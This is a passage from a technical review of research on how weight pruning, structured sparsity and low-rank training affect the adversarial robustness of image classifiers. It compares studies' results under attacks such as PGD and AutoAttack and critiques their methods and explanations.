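| LeNet-5 | 51.3% | 99.11% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 97.5% | 99.19% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 99.10% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

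Robustness again rises and then falls as activation sparsity increases. It peaks at 76% sparsity in one network and 97.5% in the other, so there is no generally good level to aim for. In LeNet-5, the DeepFool distance falls by a third from the middle row to the last, while ordinary accuracy falls by only 0.09 points.

It isn't clear that the silent neurons caused the better results in the middle rows. The penalty also shrinks the remaining activations, and other forms of regularisation make classifiers smoother without producing any zeros. A fair comparison would need a dense network with an equally strong penalty of another kind. These results also have the same weakness as the pruning results, since the only $L_\infty$ attack in the table takes a single step.

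### A contrary result from the same year

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, ranked all its weights together, deleted 98% at once, and retrained the rest for as many epochs as the original training. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at three $L_\infty$ budgets, with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3, and with a black-box attack, which uses only the network's predictions.

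| Attack | Dense | 98% of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.1 | 70.3% | 47.1% |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.2 | 30.4% | 11.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.3 | 13.6% | 4.0% |
| PGD, 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Black-box | 59.6% | 59.2% |

PGD reduces both networks to practically zero accuracy, so at this budget the dense network had practically no robust accuracy for pruning to reduce. The pruned network looks much weaker under the one-step attack, but the 13.6% that the dense network kept there is an artefact of a weak attack. PGD at a budget of 0.1 might have separated the networks, but Wang and colleagues didn't report it. They also describe the pruned networks as more vulnerable to the black-box attack, but the difference is only 0.4 points when scattered weights are pruned.

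They saw the same trend on CIFAR-10 with a wide 28-layer residual network. After losing 94% of its weights, it was half a point less accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy under the smallest one-step attack fell from 66.1% to 54.9%, and under the largest from 42.4% to 24.0%. PGD again left almost nothing, 0.5% for the dense network and 0.0% for the sparse one. (The appendix is inconsistent about the one-step budgets. The table has 0.1 to 0.3, while the accompanying text and graph use 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.)

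The referee who doubted the proof also complained that Guo and colleagues had not explained why their results conflicted with such workshop papers. Much of the conflict may come from the sparsity levels each group examined. Wang and colleagues chose the smallest network that kept its ordinary accuracy. If robustness falls before ordinary accuracy, as Guo and colleagues observed, this rule selects a network whose robustness has already started to fall. The LeNet-5 with 99.1% sparsity also did worse than its dense original. The sparse LeNet-300-100 doesn't fit this explanation, since at 98.2% sparsity it still did better than its dense original under the one-step attack. The two groups also pruned differently. One pruned in many small rounds, removing an equal share from each layer, while the other made one large cut across all layers. Neither tested whether this difference matters.

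Three years later, Merkle and Samsinger (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, called the research on this question fragmentary and said it often ignored established principles of evaluation. They attacked models pruned by several methods, under $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ limits and over a wide range of attack strengths. They found that pruning and robustness "are not mutually exclusive" and that some "sweet spots" combine a small model with good robustness. This claim is more modest than the claim that pruning protects a network, and it fits the rise-and-fall pattern better than either of the simple positions of 2018.

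### Sparsity with the number of weights held fixed

Wang and colleagues suspected that their pruned networks were fragile because they had lost capacity. Their experiment couldn't test this, since ordinary pruning makes a network both sparser and smaller. Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, separated sparsity from size by widening the network as they made it sparser.

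Their simplest network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Doubling the layer to 256 neurons doubles the number of possible connections, so they deleted half of them at random to keep the number of weights the same. They continued in this way up to 32,768 neurons, where the network has only 0.4% of its possible connections. They chose the deletions before training and never changed them. They did the same with an 11-layer VGG network and an 18-layer ResNet, both starting from a quarter of the usual width. They trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

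The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, two iterated gradient attacks (one of them PGD), and APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. Under all of them, accuracy first rose as the networks became wider and sparser, and fell only at extreme sparsity, where accuracy on unaltered images also fell. Timpl and colleagues attribute the fall to layers that have become too loosely connected to train properly. They conclude that the rapid loss of robustness in compressed networks comes from lost capacity, not sparsity.

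Timpl and colleagues chose better attacks than the 2018 studies did, but they present their results only as curves and give no attack budget. The curves can show which of two networks did better under the same attack, but not how robust either was. The paper also doesn't report transferred attacks or any other check for gradient masking.

The sparse networks' greater width also complicates the result. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, 2020), which had introduced the same technique, found that ordinary accuracy improves with width, up to a point, even when the number of weights stays fixed. The wide sparse networks may therefore have survived more attacks partly because they classified more images correctly to begin with. Any benefit could also come from the extra neurons, with sparsity serving only to keep the number of weights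 fixed. The experiment is better evidence that sparsity itself does no harm than that it helps.

The evidence for the conclusion about compressed networks is also indirect. Compression deletes the smallest weights from a large trained network. Timpl and colleagues pruned networks this way, without retraining, but tested them only with noisy weights and on images with ordinary defects such as blur. Their adversarial tests compared a small dense network with a large sparse one that had the same number of weights. For a fixed memory budget, the large sparse network is therefore probably no less robust, but the comparison doesn't show that pruning a large network preserves its robustness.

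### A learned mask at 80% sparsity

The 2026 study by Sazdar and colleagues goes beyond magnitude pruning. Their main aim is domain generalisation, training on several styles of picture and doing well on a style not in the training data. They start from an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, freeze every weight, and learn only which weights to keep. Each weight gets a keep probability, which training adjusts to lower the classification loss and reach the target sparsity.

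A second signal protects weights that serve all the training styles. For each weight, the method checks whether the gradients from the different styles have the same sign. With three styles, the score is −1 if all three signs match and +1/3 if one differs. A low score raises the keep probability and a high one reduces it. Finally, the method deletes every weight whose keep probability is below one half and leaves the rest unchanged from the dense network.

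Sazdar and colleagues compared the dense network with its 80%-sparse version under PGD, with 5 steps at the two smallest $L_\infty$ budgets and 10 at the others. The table gives accuracy on the unseen style for PACS and for OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of everyday objects. Budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Budget | PACS, dense | PACS, sparse | OfficeHome, dense | OfficeHome, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
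| None | 84.4% | 85.2% | 67.3% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 61.7% | 75.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 46.1% | 65.0% | 24.8% | 36.1% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 46.2% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

The differences at small budgets are large, and on OfficeHome the sparse network overtakes the dense one despite starting five points behind. The gap is wider on the styles used in training, where the sparse network scores 69.3% on PACS at a budget of 2 and the dense one 35.5%. At a budget of 8, the usual one for CIFAR-10, both networks fail on nearly every picture in an unseen style, so pruning gives far less protection than adversarial training.

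Learning the mask gives the sparse network 100,000 extra steps on the training pictures, and the comparison does not control for them. Those steps may have made the sparse network more confident, and a very confident network can have such a small loss gradient that a short attack makes little progress. Sazdar and colleagues did not rule out this kind of gradient masking, because they did not try AutoAttack, transferred examples or PGD runs longer than 10 steps. The gradients can't be useless, since PGD did much more damage than the one-step attack and succeeded almost completely at the largest budget. But the sparse network's advantage at small budgets could still shrink under a stronger attack.

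Their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, is that weights on which the styles disagree may also be the weights that attackers exploit. They acknowledge that disagreement between styles and sensitivity to small input changes are different quantities. Attacking the method with and without its agreement score could have tested the idea, but they compared the two versions only on unaltered pictures. They also did not attack any magnitude-pruned networks. It is therefore unclear whether the choice of weights matters or whether any mask trained for as long would have done as well.

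### Networks that are sparse from the start

Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, studied much sparser networks that never had a dense stage. The networks have three layers of 1,000 neurons that begin with 1% of their possible connections, placed at random. After each pass through the training data, the method removes the weakest connections and adds the same number elsewhere, either at random or where a rule from network science predicts a link. The last layer stays dense. The networks reach competitive accuracy on MNIST and three similar sets of small images.

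All the paper's tests damage the network and leave the images unchanged, so they give no information about adversarial examples, although the title and abstract suggest they do and the abstract lists an "adversarial attack" among them. Removing the strongest connections first brought accuracy to its minimum after a few percent of them had gone. Removing the weakest first did little harm until about 80% had gone, by which point the sparse layers had only 0.2% of their possible connections. This strongly supports the assumption behind magnitude pruning. Without a dense network for comparison, the results can't show that sparsity makes a network more tolerant of damage.

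## Removing whole neurons and lowering rank

Deleting scattered weights saves little computation on ordinary chips, because the weight matrix keeps its shape and the chips still multiply by the zeros. *SPRUNN* (2026), which proposes a pruning method, notes that scattered pruning brings little speed-up unless the pruning rate is high. Structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, filters or channels, avoids this problem and needs no special hardware. In the experiments of *S2AP* (2025), removing channels cut the number of arithmetic operations to a quarter or a fifteenth of the original.

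Another method keeps every neuron but replaces each weight matrix with a product of smaller matrices, $USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have only $r$ columns. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. At $r = 100$, the three factors have 210,000 in total. Training can update the factors directly from the start, so it also takes less compute.

Removing whole neurons and lowering rank can both make a network easier to fool, because the network may come to depend on a few strong neurons or directions.

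### Dominant neurons and dominant directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied how easily a layer could be compressed, whether or not it actually is. Each row of a layer's weight matrix $W$ holds the incoming weights of one neuron. The layer has high neuron compressibility if the $k$ neurons with the largest sums of absolute weights account for nearly all of the layer's total, so that the share $\varepsilon$ belonging to the others is small.

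Spectral compressibility has the same definition, with singular values in place of row sums. A matrix stretches or shrinks its input by different factors along different perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If the largest $k$ singular values make up nearly all of the total, a matrix of rank $k$ can closely approximate the original.

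Barsbey and colleagues add a measure of spread, $\beta$, defined so that the $k$-th largest value is $(1-\beta)$ times the largest. For $k = 2$, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both have $\varepsilon = 1/7$, but $\beta$ is 0.8 for the first and 0 for the second.

### An example with 4 × 4 matrices

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and also of its squared singular values. Here are three layers with four inputs, four neurons and a Frobenius norm of 2:

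| Non-zero weights | Singular values | Largest stretch, $L_2$ | Largest stretch, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neurons, each with a weight of 1 on a different input | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One neuron with four weights of 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| One neuron with one weight of 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first layer stretches any change to its input by a factor of 1. The second turns a change of 0.5 to every input, which has $L_2$ length 1, into a change of length 2, so an attacker will aim along that direction. Random noise is no more harmful in the second layer than in the first, because the squared stretch averaged over all directions is 1 for every layer in the table. That average depends only on the Frobenius norm and the number of inputs.

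The largest stretch for $L_\infty$ changes is the largest row sum. Concentrating the second layer's weights on a single input, as in the third layer, halves the $L_\infty$ stretch but does not reduce the $L_2$ stretch. Sparsity within a neuron and sparsity across neurons are therefore different properties and can have opposite effects.

However, a layer that doubles the attacker's change may also double the distance between the classes, in which case the attacker gains nothing. Compression alone also can't increase the largest stretch. Deleting three neurons from the first layer leaves singular values of 1, 0, 0, 0 and a Frobenius norm of only 1. Reaching 2, 0, 0, 0 requires the remaining weight to grow, which can happen when a penalty pushes a network towards few neurons during training or when someone retrains it after pruning.

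### Bounds for a layer and for a network

For a layer with $h$ inputs and $h$ neurons, Barsbey and colleagues prove that the largest $L_2$ stretch satisfies

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F,$$

where $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The first two factors describe the structure of the layer and the last describes its scale. Multiplying every weight by ten changes only the last. Without this separation, compressibility would imply nothing about the stretch, since anyone could make the stretch smaller by shrinking all the weights. At a given scale, fewer dominant directions and a wider spread among them both raise the bound.

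The upper bound is 1 for the first layer in the table, which is exact, and 4 for the second, which is twice the true value. Because the upper bound can be this loose, the lower bound in the paper's appendix is better evidence for the mechanism. By that bound, the largest singular value is at least $\|W\|_F/\sqrt{k}$ when exactly $k$ singular values are non-zero.

The $L_\infty$ bound has the same form, with neurons in place of directions. It also becomes smaller if each neuron has only a few large weights, so scattered sparsity helps here, although it doesn't appear in the $L_2$ bound.

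Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a bound for the network, but a pessimistic one, since it assumes that the direction each layer amplifies most is also the one that the next layer amplifies most. Suppose the second layer in the table feeds into a copy of itself. The first copy sends its amplified change to a single neuron, whereas the second copy responds most to equal changes on all four inputs. The two together stretch a change by 2, not by 4. Barsbey and colleagues correct for this with an alignment factor $A_l$ between layers $l$ and $l+1$, which is 0.5 here and never needs to exceed 1. For $m$ layers with the same compressibility,

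$$L \le \prod_{l=1}^{m} \left[\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W_l\|_F\right]\prod_{l=1}^{m-1} A_l .$$

Computing $A_l$ exactly would mean checking every pattern of active and inactive neurons, so it is approximated in practice. In a two-class network with logistic loss, an attack with budget $\delta$ can raise the average loss by at most $\delta L$ times the dual norm of the output weights.

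To test the bound, they trained networks of different ranks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The bound was about ten times the actual increase in loss, which is too loose to certify anything useful, but the two were closely correlated across networks (0.947).

### The loss of robust accuracy

Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network to recognise digits, with one hidden layer of 400 neurons and a penalty on the sum of the singular values of its weights. They reset the Frobenius norm to the same value after every step, so that the penalty could change the structure of the weights but not their overall size. Accuracy under attack fell sharply as the penalty increased.

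They then trained similar networks on CIFAR-10 and examined the directions of 100 attacks. The attacks used all 20 leading singular directions against the unpenalised network but concentrated on a few against the penalised one. On one image, PGD converged to the strongest direction within six steps, and a black-box attack reached it after about 200.

The experiments on larger networks used low-rank factors or the group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole rows of weights towards zero. Robust accuracy fell in fully connected networks, three kinds of convolutional network and transformers. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The main attack was APGD, but a ResNet-18 gave similar results under AutoAttack and an attack that needs no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the results.

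The clearest figures come from two transformers, a ViT classifying CIFAR-10 and a Swin classifying SVHN, both fine-tuned with a group lasso and attacked with an $L_\infty$ budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Penalty | ViT, unaltered | ViT, attacked | Swin, unaltered | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
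| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Swin lost 30 points of accuracy under attack and less than two on unaltered images, so its loss of robustness isn't just a general decline. The weak penalties did little harm, and in two of the convolutional networks they raised robust accuracy slightly before it fell.

A standard group lasso also shrinks the weights, which helps robustness at first, so Barsbey and colleagues used a version that ignores scale for their main ResNet experiments. The shrinkage may partly explain why other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* describes a study in which structured pruning under ordinary training acted as a regulariser and made networks about as robust as adversarial training does. This directly contradicts the findings of Barsbey and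 colleagues, whereas results on scattered sparsity do not. A modest gain is plausible if pruning or its penalty reduces the scale of the weights, but matching adversarial training would be surprising.

Adversarial training doesn't remove the effect. When half of each training batch consisted of adversarial examples, robust accuracy was higher but still fell as compressibility rose. The weakness also carries over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, froze them, and fitted a new output layer for CIFAR-10. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust the new classifier was. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on captioned photographs and tested it on ImageNet classes it had not been fine-tuned to recognise.

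A further experiment separated the effect of compressibility from that of scale. Increasing either compressibility or the Frobenius norm made networks easier to fool with a change tailored to each image, but only increasing compressibility made them vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which the same change fools the network on many images. One would expect this if a compressible network has a few directions that are sensitive whatever the input.

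### Pruned networks and possible remedies

Most of these networks were easy to prune but still had all their neurons. Barsbey and colleagues did prune filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, one ordinary and one trained to be compressible. The ordinary network was more robust before pruning, and no pruned version of the compressible one matched that robustness. But when they removed many filters, the ordinary network deteriorated much faster and ended up less robust than the compressible one. The compressible network is therefore the better choice for heavy pruning.

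When networks were retrained after pruning, their robust accuracy fell much faster than their ordinary accuracy as pruning increased, even if the retraining used adversarial examples.

They tried three remedies:

- Choose the number of filters to remove from each layer so that every layer loses the same share $\varepsilon$ of its total weight. Removing the same number from each can create a bottleneck in layers that need most of their filters.
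- Penalise differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer, which reduces the spread $\beta$.
- Penalise the alignment between the dominant directions of neighbouring layers.

Combining the first two improved both ordinary and robust accuracy after pruning, and the third made compressible networks more robust. Barsbey and colleagues doubt that any such measure can remove the danger completely. They recommend moderate pruning combined with other ways of saving memory, such as storing weights at lower precision.

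### Training at low rank

Two years earlier, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, had found a similar weakness in networks trained at low rank. They argue that the singular values grow to make up for the missing parameters. A measurement in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) fits this account. In one layer of a VGG16 network, low-rank training reduced the number of singular values from 128 to 64, and the largest was 2.78, compared with 1.86 in the ordinary network.

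Savostianova and colleagues measure the problem by the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Their remedy, CondLR, moves the singular values into a narrow band around their typical size after every training step. The table compares CondLR, at its best setting for each level of compression, with plain low-rank training. The attack is the fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.06 for MNIST and 0.006 for CIFAR-10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

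| Training | Parameters removed | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Plain low rank | 80% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| CondLR | 50% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| CondLR | 80% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 42.4% |

Plain low-rank training lost 14 points of accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and less than three on unaltered images. CondLR recovered all of this loss at 50% compression but not at 80%. The study included no stronger attack or adversarial training, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The attack budget on CIFAR-10 was also only about 1.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

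The condition number is a doubtful explanation, because Savostianova and colleagues leave out singular values of zero. By their definition, a matrix with singular values 2, 0, 0, 0 has a condition number of 1, which is the best possible and the same as for 1, 1, 1, 1. A low condition number is supposed to mean that a small relative change in the input causes a small relative change in the output. For a matrix of reduced rank, this holds only if the input has no component in the directions that the matrix discards. If an input has a component of 0.1 along the direction with singular value 2 and a component of 1 along a discarded direction, removing the 0.1 changes the input by about 10% but the output by 100%.

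In a contrary result for language models, *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that factorised models lost less accuracy under attack, and attributed this to the removal of small singular values. The results may differ because the rank of these models was lowered after training. Removing small singular values leaves the largest one unchanged, whereas it can grow during low-rank training.

### Scattered pruning that goes too far

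Guo and colleagues claim that moderate pruning of scattered weights improves robustness. Barsbey and colleagues' findings concern a different property, so they don't refute this claim, and in one respect they support it, since a penalty on individual weights made up for the harm that neuron compressibility did under $L_\infty$ attacks. The penalty didn't reduce the harm from spectral compressibility under $L_2$ attacks, as the last two layers in the 4 × 4 example would suggest.

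Extreme sparsity can also lower rank, because scattered pruning starts to empty whole rows and columns of the weight matrices. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, argue that this is why robustness falls. In their account, moderate sparsity helps robustness by lowering the Lipschitz constant, as in Guo and colleagues' theorem, but excessive sparsity hurts it by raising the condition number. Unlike Savostianova and colleagues, they include zero singular values when calculating the condition number, so a single empty row can make it infinite.

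But an infinite condition number can't itself make a network fragile. A neuron with an empty row has a constant output, so deleting it, and adjusting the next layer's constant terms if necessary, doesn't change what the network computes. The condition number may then become finite, but every adversarial example still works. Feng and colleagues' main theorem implies that the Lipschitz constant is at most twice the condition number times the norm of the weights, so a high condition number allows a high Lipschitz constant but doesn't cause one.

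Their remedy works better than their explanation. It adds the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm to the loss during adversarial training. They tested it on a wide 28-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 and AutoAttack:

| Weights at zero | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.92% | 54.09% |
| 95% | 45.61% | 53.54% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the drop in performance from raising sparsity from 90% to 95%. Feng and colleagues also observed lower condition numbers during training with their method. But the penalty directly shrinks all the weights in a layer by the same proportion, which leaves the condition number unchanged. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for controlling the scale of the weights than for controlling their condition number.

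The evidence that moderate sparsity helps is weaker. Feng and colleagues report that accuracy under PGD rose from 68.68% in the dense network to 72.76% at 90% sparsity, while two other pruning methods lowered accuracy. In their main results, the same kind of network at the same sparsity reaches only 57.63% under PGD. The two experiments used different versions of adversarial training, but the paper doesn't explain the 15-point gap, and the main results include no dense network for comparison.

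## Sparse networks trained against attacks

If Mądry and colleagues are right that robustness takes extra capacity, an adversarially trained network should have fewer weights to spare than an ordinary one. Anyone who needs a robust network for a small device can train a small network on adversarial examples from the start, or train a large one and prune it. In *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye and colleagues (2019) developed an early method of adversarial pruning, which aims to preserve both robust and ordinary accuracy.

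### A small network or a pruned large one

*Adversarial Pruning*, a survey and benchmark by Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), describes the method of Ye and colleagues. The method starts from a dense, adversarially trained network and looks for weights that keep the loss on adversarial examples low while only a fixed number of them are non-zero. Gradient descent can't enforce this limit directly, so the method splits the problem into two easier ones and alternates between them, which shrinks many weights towards zero. It then deletes the smallest weights and trains the rest on adversarial examples again.

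*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared several sparse networks with a small dense one that had the same number of weights. All of them went through adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the full-sized network was a ResNet-18. The attack was 20-step PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The other CIFAR-10 results below use the same budget.

| Network | Weights kept | Robust accuracy |
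|---|---|---|
| Full-sized, dense | 100% | 51.10% |
| Small, dense | 10% | 46.81% |
| Full-sized, random weights deleted | 10% | 47.09% |
| Full-sized, random weights deleted, different share in each layer | 10% | 49.74% |
| Full-sized, smallest weights deleted after a first training run | 10% | 49.31% |
| Full-sized, connections move during training | 10% | 50.97% |

The best sparse network is four points more robust than the small dense one and almost matches the full-sized one. Keeping the full width makes little difference by itself, since a network with randomly deleted weights is only 0.3 points more robust than the small dense one. More than half of the four points come from choosing how much to delete from each layer, even when the weights within each layer are deleted at random.

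None of these sparse networks inherits its weights from a large robust network, so a good pattern of connections can be enough. The comparison doesn't show whether inheriting weights, as in the method of Ye and colleagues, would help further.

The idea that the choice of which weights to keep matters more than their trained values comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis of 2019. It holds that a dense network contains a sparse subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can match the whole network when trained alone from its original starting weights. *The Search for Sparse, Robust Neural Networks* (Cosentino, Zaiter and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial training to search for such tickets. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tickets could beat the original network under attack with up to about 96% of the weights removed. The 2019 result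 is now mainly of historical interest because it was measured with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, before AutoAttack was introduced.

### How HYDRA learns which weights to keep

Magnitude pruning would delete a small weight even if it mattered a great deal under attack. HYDRA, which Sehwag, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures importance by the loss on adversarial examples. It works as follows:

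1. Train a dense network on adversarial examples, then freeze its weights $w$.
2. Give every weight a score, at first proportional to the weight's size.
3. Keep the weights with the highest scores in each layer and temporarily set the others to zero.
4. Attack this pruned network with PGD and compute its loss on the resulting examples.
5. Adjust the scores to reduce that loss, and return to step 3.
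6. After a set number of passes through the training data, delete the low-scoring weights for good and train the remaining ones on adversarial examples.

If $M(s,k)$ is a mask with a 1 for each of the $k$ weights that the scores $s$ select and a 0 for the rest, the search solves

$$\min_s \hat{L}\big(w \odot M(s,k)\big),$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the loss under attack and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

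Step 5 needs a trick. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. HYDRA instead treats each entry of the mask as if it rose and fell with its score. Let $\tilde{w}_i$ be the value the pruned network uses for weight $i$, which is $w_i$ or zero. The score's gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial s_i} \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial \tilde{w}_i}.$$

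Suppose a weight of 0.5 is currently pruned, and the loss would fall by 2 for each unit increase in the connection's value from zero. The score's gradient is $0.5 \times (-2) = -1$, so gradient descent raises the score, and the weight may return. In the same way, gradient descent lowers the score of a large weight that makes attacks easier, and that weight may be pruned.

HYDRA deletes the same share from every layer. A later method, HARP, also learns how much to delete from each layer by adding penalty terms to the search.

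### How S2AP smooths the search

The mask can change abruptly, because a tiny change in two scores near the cut-off is enough to swap one weight for another. *S2AP* (2025) adds a safeguard to any method that searches with scores. Instead of minimising the loss at the current scores, it minimises the worst loss near them:

$$\min_s \max_{\|z_l\| \le \gamma\|s_l\|} \hat{L}\big(w \odot M(s+z,k)\big),$$

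where $s_l$ are the scores in layer $l$ and $z_l$ is a disturbance to them. In each round, S2AP takes one step that changes the scores in the direction that increases the loss. It scales the disturbance back in any layer where it exceeds the limit, computes the gradient at the disturbed scores, updates the scores with that gradient, and then removes the disturbance. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ is 0.001, so the disturbance is at most a thousandth of the size of a layer's scores. The final retraining applies the same idea to the weights that remain.

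The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for HYDRA with and without S2AP, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The middle columns give the accuracy immediately after the search has chosen the weights, and the last two give it after retraining.

| Weights deleted | HYDRA, before retraining | With S2AP, before retraining | HYDRA, after retraining | With S2AP, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
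| 80% | 48.56% | 48.98% | 47.55% | 48.30% |
| 90% | 47.41% | 48.06% | 46.76% | 47.27% |
| 95% | 45.55% | 45.61% | 42.95% | 44.21% |
| 99% | 35.15% | 36.74% | 36.10% | 37.24% |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. None in the last two columns exceeds the larger of the two spreads between repeated runs. Across three kinds of network, four levels of sparsity, and both HYDRA and HARP, S2AP gave the higher average after retraining in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and 20 of 24 on SVHN. The SVHN results for one wide network were erratic, with S2AP raising HYDRA's robust accuracy by 11 points at 99% sparsity and lowering it by 5 points at 95%.

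Retraining also makes up for most of the robust accuracy lost by pruning the wrong weights. On a VGG-16 with 99% of its weights pruned, S2AP improved HYDRA's robust accuracy from 20.54% to 29.67% before retraining, but only from 33.24% to 34.09% after retraining.

More surprisingly, retraining on adversarial examples made the ResNet-18 less robust at every sparsity except 99%. *S2AP* doesn't explain this, but adversarial training is known to reduce robustness if it continues too long.

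### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on training images keeps rising during a long run of adversarial training, while robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls. The dense ResNet-18 of Chen and colleagues peaked at 51.10% robust accuracy on test images and ended at 43.61% after 200 epochs. By then, its robust accuracy was 38.82 percentage points higher on training images than on test images.

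Chen and colleagues suspected that a sparse network would have less capacity to memorise its training examples, and tried two kinds of sparsity. Static sparsity fixes the connections before adversarial training begins. Their version, Robust Bird, first trains a dense network with standard training, which takes much less computation than adversarial training. After each pass through the data, it records which weights magnitude pruning would keep. Once that list barely changes between passes, usually early in training, it fixes the list, resets the weights to their starting values and begins adversarial training.

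Dynamic sparsity changes which connections a network has during training. Flying Bird starts with a random sparse network. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes some of the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections where the gradient of the loss is largest. A variant, Flying Bird+, also changes the total number of connections. It prunes more when the gap between training and test robustness keeps widening, and adds more connections when the loss on held-out images stops improving.

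| Network | Weights deleted | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 51.10% | 43.61% | 38.82 |
| Small dense | same size as 90% | 46.81% | 45.48% | 13.86 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09% | 46.56% | 16.62 |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 50.97% | 48.10% | 20.07 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 50.88% | 49.27% | 15.16 |

All the smaller networks overfit less, including the small dense one, so much of the effect comes from having fewer weights. The small dense network has the narrowest gap but also the lowest peak robustness, so a narrow gap alone doesn't make a network better. Flying Bird is better because it narrows the gap while keeping nearly all of the full-size dense network's peak robustness.

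Light pruning did little to reduce robust overfitting. With 40% of the weights removed, Flying Bird+ ended training with 43.45% robust accuracy, about the same as the dense network. Its final robust accuracy rose to 44.95% at 60% sparsity, 47.51% at 80% and 49.27% at 90%, then slipped to 48.84% at 95%. On VGG-16 at 80% sparsity, Robust Bird overfitted more than the dense network, losing more robust accuracy between its best and final points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

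The benefit also depends on which versions of the networks are compared. A simpler cure for robust overfitting is to keep the version that did best on held-out images. Under AutoAttack, the best dense network scored 47.41% on CIFAR-10. At 80% sparsity, the best versions of Flying Bird, Flying Bird+ and Robust Bird scored 47.55%, 47.06% and 45.90%, so sparsity adds almost nothing to robust accuracy when the best version is kept. Among the networks at the end of training, the dense one scored 41.59% and the sparse ones between 42.45% and 44.09%, a gain of up to 2.5 points.

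The remaining advantage of sparse training is that it needs less computation. Flying Bird at 80% sparsity needs about 31% of the arithmetic of dense adversarial training, though ordinary chips would achieve little of that reduction.

Chen and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to a flatter loss, which rises less when the weights change slightly. Their evidence is mostly plots of the loss around a few networks. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because adversarial examples transferred from another network did far less damage than white-box attacks.

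### What survives a uniform test

Published figures for adversarial pruning are hard to compare, since the networks, training recipes and attacks all differ. Piras and colleagues counted 26 methods, of which only nine had faced AutoAttack in their original papers. They took the methods with usable code, pruned the same networks to the same sparsity, and ran AutoAttack on all of them. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the methods delete single weights:

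| Method | Dense network it started from | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
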